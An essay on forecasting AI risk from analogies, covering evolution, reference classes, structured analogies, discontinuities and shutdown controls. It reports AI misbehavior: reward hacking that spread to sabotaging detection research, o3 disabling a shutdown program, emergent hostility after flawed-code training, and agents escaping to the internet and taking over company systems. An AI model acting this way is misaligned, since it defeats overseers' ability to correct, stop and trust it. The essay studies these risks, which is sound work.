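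Analogies can also help people find the source of a disagreement quickly. If one person thinks of AI as a chimpanzee and another thinks of it as Google Maps, they can discover that they disagree about whether developers design an AI's behavior or only influence it. Cotra objected to the Google Maps comparison because programmers wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, while nobody writes such code for a modern AI model.

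Another suggestion was to present a rival analogy alongside one's own and explain which is better, which works well for Barnett's two animals. Dogs are gentler than chimpanzees largely because people bred them for gentleness over thousands of generations. Training an AI model changes the numbers that determine its behavior, which is more like breeding an animal than raising one, so this point favors the golden retriever analogy. But breeders could observe adult dogs that were strong enough to hurt someone, while developers can't safely run that test on an AI strong enough to overpower them, which favors the chimpanzee analogy. Comparing the two helps identify the main question, whether an AI's good behavior would last once nobody could correct it, though neither analogy answers it.

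Barnett also complained that people on the forum LessWrong seemed to him to object much more to comparing AI with domesticated animals than to comparing it with aliens, even though nobody has ever met an alien. One commenter replied that overall similarity is the wrong standard, because physics textbooks usefully compare electromagnetic fields with shaken strings. The two things need to be alike only in the way the argument requires.

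### What evolution selected for

The comparison between AI training and human evolution shows how hard that can be to establish. Natural selection favored genes that made more copies of themselves, but people don't try to spread their genes as widely as possible. They use contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Nate Soares and others conclude that training an AI to achieve one goal may likewise produce an AI with a different goal.

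Soares also uses evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields while its alignment fails to keep up. Human brains changed little over the last few thousand years, yet people went from farming to spaceflight.

Pope (2023) rejects both arguments in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution shaped the process by which people learn, and each person then learned from scratch in their own surroundings. Ancient people on the savanna and modern people in cities are more like two separately trained models than like one model moved to a new situation. Pope thinks the better comparison is with how a person's values form during their lifetime, through rewards and through surprises that correct the brain's predictions.

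Pope attributes the sudden rise of human abilities to culture, which preserved some of the knowledge that would otherwise have been lost when people died. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Other animals lose nearly all of this learning at death. Even if human culture kept only one part in 10,000, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI developers have no such wasted learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly if it took over AI research, but expects researchers to be able to experiment and correct mistakes along the way.

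Pope concludes that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and that cause is absent from AI development, evolution shouldn't influence our forecasts at all. He illustrates this with a carmaker run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but carmakers that don't use landmines have nothing to learn from this. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would also rule out most other arguments from past cases. Perhaps those arguments should be ruled out, since Hesse also rejected analogies when the target case lacked something essential to the cause.

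The more serious difficulty is knowing what caused the jump in human abilities. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Pope writes that other animals can pass information to the next generation only through genes, but young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching adults, and humpback whales copy each other's songs. If many species had some culture and only one built cities, culture alone can't explain the jump. A small improvement in human brains might have made the difference, and if so, a small improvement in AI might also cause a large jump in ability.

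### Evidence from trained models

The two comparisons also make different predictions about an AI's aims, which researchers can test on AI models directly.

| | Evolution | Learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| What corresponds to AI training | Natural selection among genes | Rewards and corrections that change one brain |
| Prediction | A model can do well throughout training and still pursue a different aim in a new situation | A model mostly comes to want what its training rewarded |
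| If a model behaves badly | Better rewards may not help | Developers can trace the problem to particular rewards or data and fix it |

An experiment shows that the first prediction can come true. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. The experiment compared one trained system in two situations, so Pope's objection to the evolution analogy doesn't apply. But the coin and the end of the level had always been in the same place during training, and training on more varied levels made the mistake much less common.

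More recent results support parts of both predictions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. No one had rewarded it for such answers. But when the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, the hostility didn't appear.

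Anthropic found something similar that November. In 12 percent of trials, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage research meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehavior. In both studies, narrow training changed the model's behavior more broadly in a way few people would have predicted, as supporters of the evolution analogy fear, but the researchers could also trace the problem to its source and greatly reduce it, as Pope would expect.

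The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence for the evolution analogy than it may seem. Developers can fail to reward what they want, or a model can fail to adopt the goal they reward, and the evolution analogy is about the second failure. OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to do better on a test, which is close to what their training had rewarded. The human equivalent would be a person obsessed with having as many descendants as possible, which is the opposite of what the analogy describes.

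The experiments are better evidence than evolution about how training shapes aims. But none of these models could have overpowered its developers, so the experiments don't show whether a much more powerful AI would behave the same way.

### Reference class tennis

Barnett's advice to search for all the relevant cases assumes that people can agree on which cases are relevant. Forecasters call the difficulty of choosing these cases the reference class problem. If it can be solved, the method works very well. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, and people who made no such plans expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early. In another study, Japanese students expected to complete essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they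 usually finished. They would have predicted more accurately from their record than from their plans. Psychologists call predicting from past cases the *outside view* and reasoning from the details of the present case the *inside view*.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson took an outside view of the future as a whole. He pointed out that economic output had doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years and then began doubling about every 15 years. Including earlier periods, he identified four "growth modes".

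| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industry | 1730 | 15 years (58 at first) | about 57 times |

Hanson inferred that another transition might come, perhaps because of AI, after which the economy would double every one to two weeks. Applying the speedups in the table to a 15-year doubling time gives 3 to 14 weeks instead, so the forecast depends a good deal on the inputs even if one accepts the reference class. The class also mixes different quantities, since the first row measures brain size, the second population, and the last the size of the economy.

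Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog they shared in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself very rapidly, while Hanson expected faster growth across the whole economy. Yudkowsky later returned to the dispute in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, which describes "reference class tennis", a game in which each side answers the other's reference class with its own:

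- A contributor to LessWrong compared the predicted AI revolution with religious and political beliefs in a coming new world, which supposedly had a success rate of zero. On this view, nothing much will happen.
- Hanson compared it with the beginnings of farming and industry, so growth will speed up everywhere.
- Yudkowsky said that, if forced to play, he would compare it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, so people who expect the future to resemble the past will be badly wrong.

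People could say afterward which past event AI had most resembled, but that doesn't help them make a forecast. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2005 in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, arguing that an outside view needs past cases that are nearly interchangeable, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding on the answer. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

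Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion. He said he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his answers had gone well beyond extending the growth figures. He saw the difference between inside and outside views as a matter of degree, and thought what mattered was how reliable each side's concepts had proved elsewhere. "Economic growth" had a long record of use in forecasting, while "self-improving intelligence" had almost none. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky's 2008 defense of reasoning about causes, argued that people who extended the graph of computing power had done better than those with theories about why progress would speed up or slow down.

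In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view". He had heard it applied to extending trends, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, and plain intuition. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. The phrase had gained a good reputation from forecasting research, including psychologist Philip Tetlock's, but people were using it to defend methods that this research had never tested.

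In a reply, Yudkowsky suggested a useful rule. If the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the argument is an analogy and shouldn't be trusted on the reputation of reference class forecasting. By this rule, the Japanese students' next essay belongs with their earlier ones, but AI doesn't belong with farming and industry. Another commenter pointed out that people still have to judge how different the cases are, although this is much easier for essays than for AI.

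### Can a procedure improve analogies?

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether a fixed procedure would make forecasts from analogies more accurate. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), they asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. For each conflict, the experts listed as many similar ones as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict they were predicting. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so the experts couldn't adjust it to suit their expectations.

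| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The unaided experts did little better than chance. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice forecasts and concluded that expertise added little. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28 percent of 68 high-confidence forecasts were correct, compared with 41 percent of 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust the confident experts more.

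The procedure therefore helped, though its forecasts were still wrong more often than right. The 60 percent figure is harder to interpret, because experts who could recall several cases and had lived through one may simply have known more. Wars and labor disputes have many precedents, but someone asked to name two earlier events similar to the creation of superintelligence would have to stretch the meaning of "similar".

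Green and Armstrong later used the method to forecast the outcome of what they called the global warming alarm. They asked experts with different viewpoints to suggest past alarms in which scientists, politicians and the media had warned of environmental catastrophe and demanded strong action. They then scored 26 alarms on how accurate the warnings had been and whether government action had helped.

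In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the plan but disputed the scores. He had done research on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. The authors had scored the radon warnings as wrong in direction, as though the gas prevented cancer. A commenter noticed that they hadn't scored any of the 26 warnings as accurate. The warning that CFCs would damage the ozone layer was right and seems to meet all their criteria, so they had either left it out or scored it as wrong. Their rules specified the steps in advance but couldn't prevent biased judgments in carrying them out.

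### A search for sudden jumps

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts took a different approach to the question behind the sharp left turn by studying how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its previous trend. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

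The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the technology is 95 years ahead of schedule. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump unmistakable. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

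The same data can make such jumps sound common or rare:

- 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump.
- About 14 percent of all progress came from such jumps.
- An average trend had about 0.001 of them a year, or roughly a 1 percent chance in any decade.

Someone who expects AI to leap ahead can quote the first figure, and someone expecting steady progress can quote the third. The third is low partly because some trends cover thousands of years in which little happened. All three are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

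The results also depend on what one measures and how one extends the trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per pound of explosive but showed no clear jump in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the right trend is the accelerating growth seen in warships. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) acknowledges that the method involved many judgments, but would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events.

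Grace's most useful finding for AI may be an explanation of one kind of jump. Early aircraft got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing because none could fly that far. The first that could, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone who had followed aircraft speed and range could have predicted this jump. Similarly, an AI that gradually becomes more reliable might make little difference to a business until it can finish a whole job unsupervised, and then make a large difference. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, showed no substantial jump, but two trends are too few to support a general conclusion.

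### A test in six steps

These attempts suggest a way to test any argument from a past case to AI:

1. State the conclusion precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. Name the cause that produced the outcome in the past case.
3. Check whether that cause is present in AI.
4. List all the similar cases before looking at how they turned out.
5. Find the best case for the opposite conclusion.
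6. Say what evidence would change the verdict.

The claim that emergency brakes on elevators show that AI shutdown controls "will work" is too vague. A better version is that if operators decide to stop a frontier AI system, a control they installed beforehand will stop every copy of it within a minute. Whoever states the claim has to choose the time limit and decide whether to include superintelligence or, as here, only today's models.

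Elevator brakes work because they don't depend on the part that fails. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had the rope cut. The rope had been holding back a spring, which then pushed catches into the guide rails and stopped the platform. Modern elevators have a separate device that measures the car's speed and clamps the car to its rails if it goes too fast. Speed is easy to measure, and the car can't leave its shaft or anticipate the brake. Engineers could reasonably disagree about which of these features matters most.

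AI systems share only some of these features. A switch that cuts the power to a data center works without the model's cooperation. But a model can run in several places at once, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet and took control of part of the company's systems. The trigger for a shutdown is also much less clear than speed, since OpenAI's staff kept the test running after an alarm that came weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

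AI models can also react to a shutdown control. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model disabled the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, even though Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that such resistance disappeared when they made clear in the instructions that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. The behavior may therefore have come from confusion about priorities rather than a wish to survive, but either explanation would distinguish AI models from elevators.

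The reference class for the fourth step could be devices meant to stop a dangerous process already under way. The third column records whether anyone or anything involved can react to the device in advance.

| Device | What it stops | Can anyone react in advance? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator brake | A falling car | No | Very few deaths from falling cars |
| Emergency shutdown of a reactor | A chain reaction | No | Usually works, but added to the power surge at Chernobyl |
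| Blowout preventer | An oil well out of control | No | Failed to seal the Deepwater Horizon well in 2010 |
| Stock market trading halt | Panic selling | Yes, the traders | China abandoned its new system after four trading days in 2016 |
| Kill switch in the WannaCry worm | Malicious software | Yes, its authors | Stopped the first version in 2017, but later versions lacked it |

The list suggests that stopping devices do worse when somebody can plan around them. However, only two of the five cases involve such a person, and anyone who adds a well-known case like Deepwater Horizon already knows how it ended. A fairer method would be for people who disagree about AI to agree on a rule for inclusion, which might be hard, and then ask someone else to find the cases.

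China's trading halt is probably the best opposing case. Trading stopped for the day if prices fell by 7 percent. As prices approached that limit, investors had a reason to sell before they lost the chance, which could push prices down faster. On January 7, 2016, the market closed within half an hour of opening. An AI that expected to be shut down might also act sooner. But the traders could sell freely until the halt, while an AI confined to one data center may have few ways to act on what it expects. How much the Chinese case counts against shutdown controls depends on how well developers confine their models.

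The elevator comparison fails as a forecast because the brake depends partly on confinement and a clear trigger, which are unreliable in AI. It still suggests how to engineer shutdown controls, by keeping the trigger and power supply out of the system's reach and making stopping the default. Confidence in these controls should rise if outside testers tell a capable model to resist shutdown and it fails in several hundred varied attempts. Confidence should fall if operators try to stop a system outside a test and some copies keep running. People would still have to judge whether a model told to resist tries as hard as one with its own reasons, and how long the test result would remain valid as models improve.
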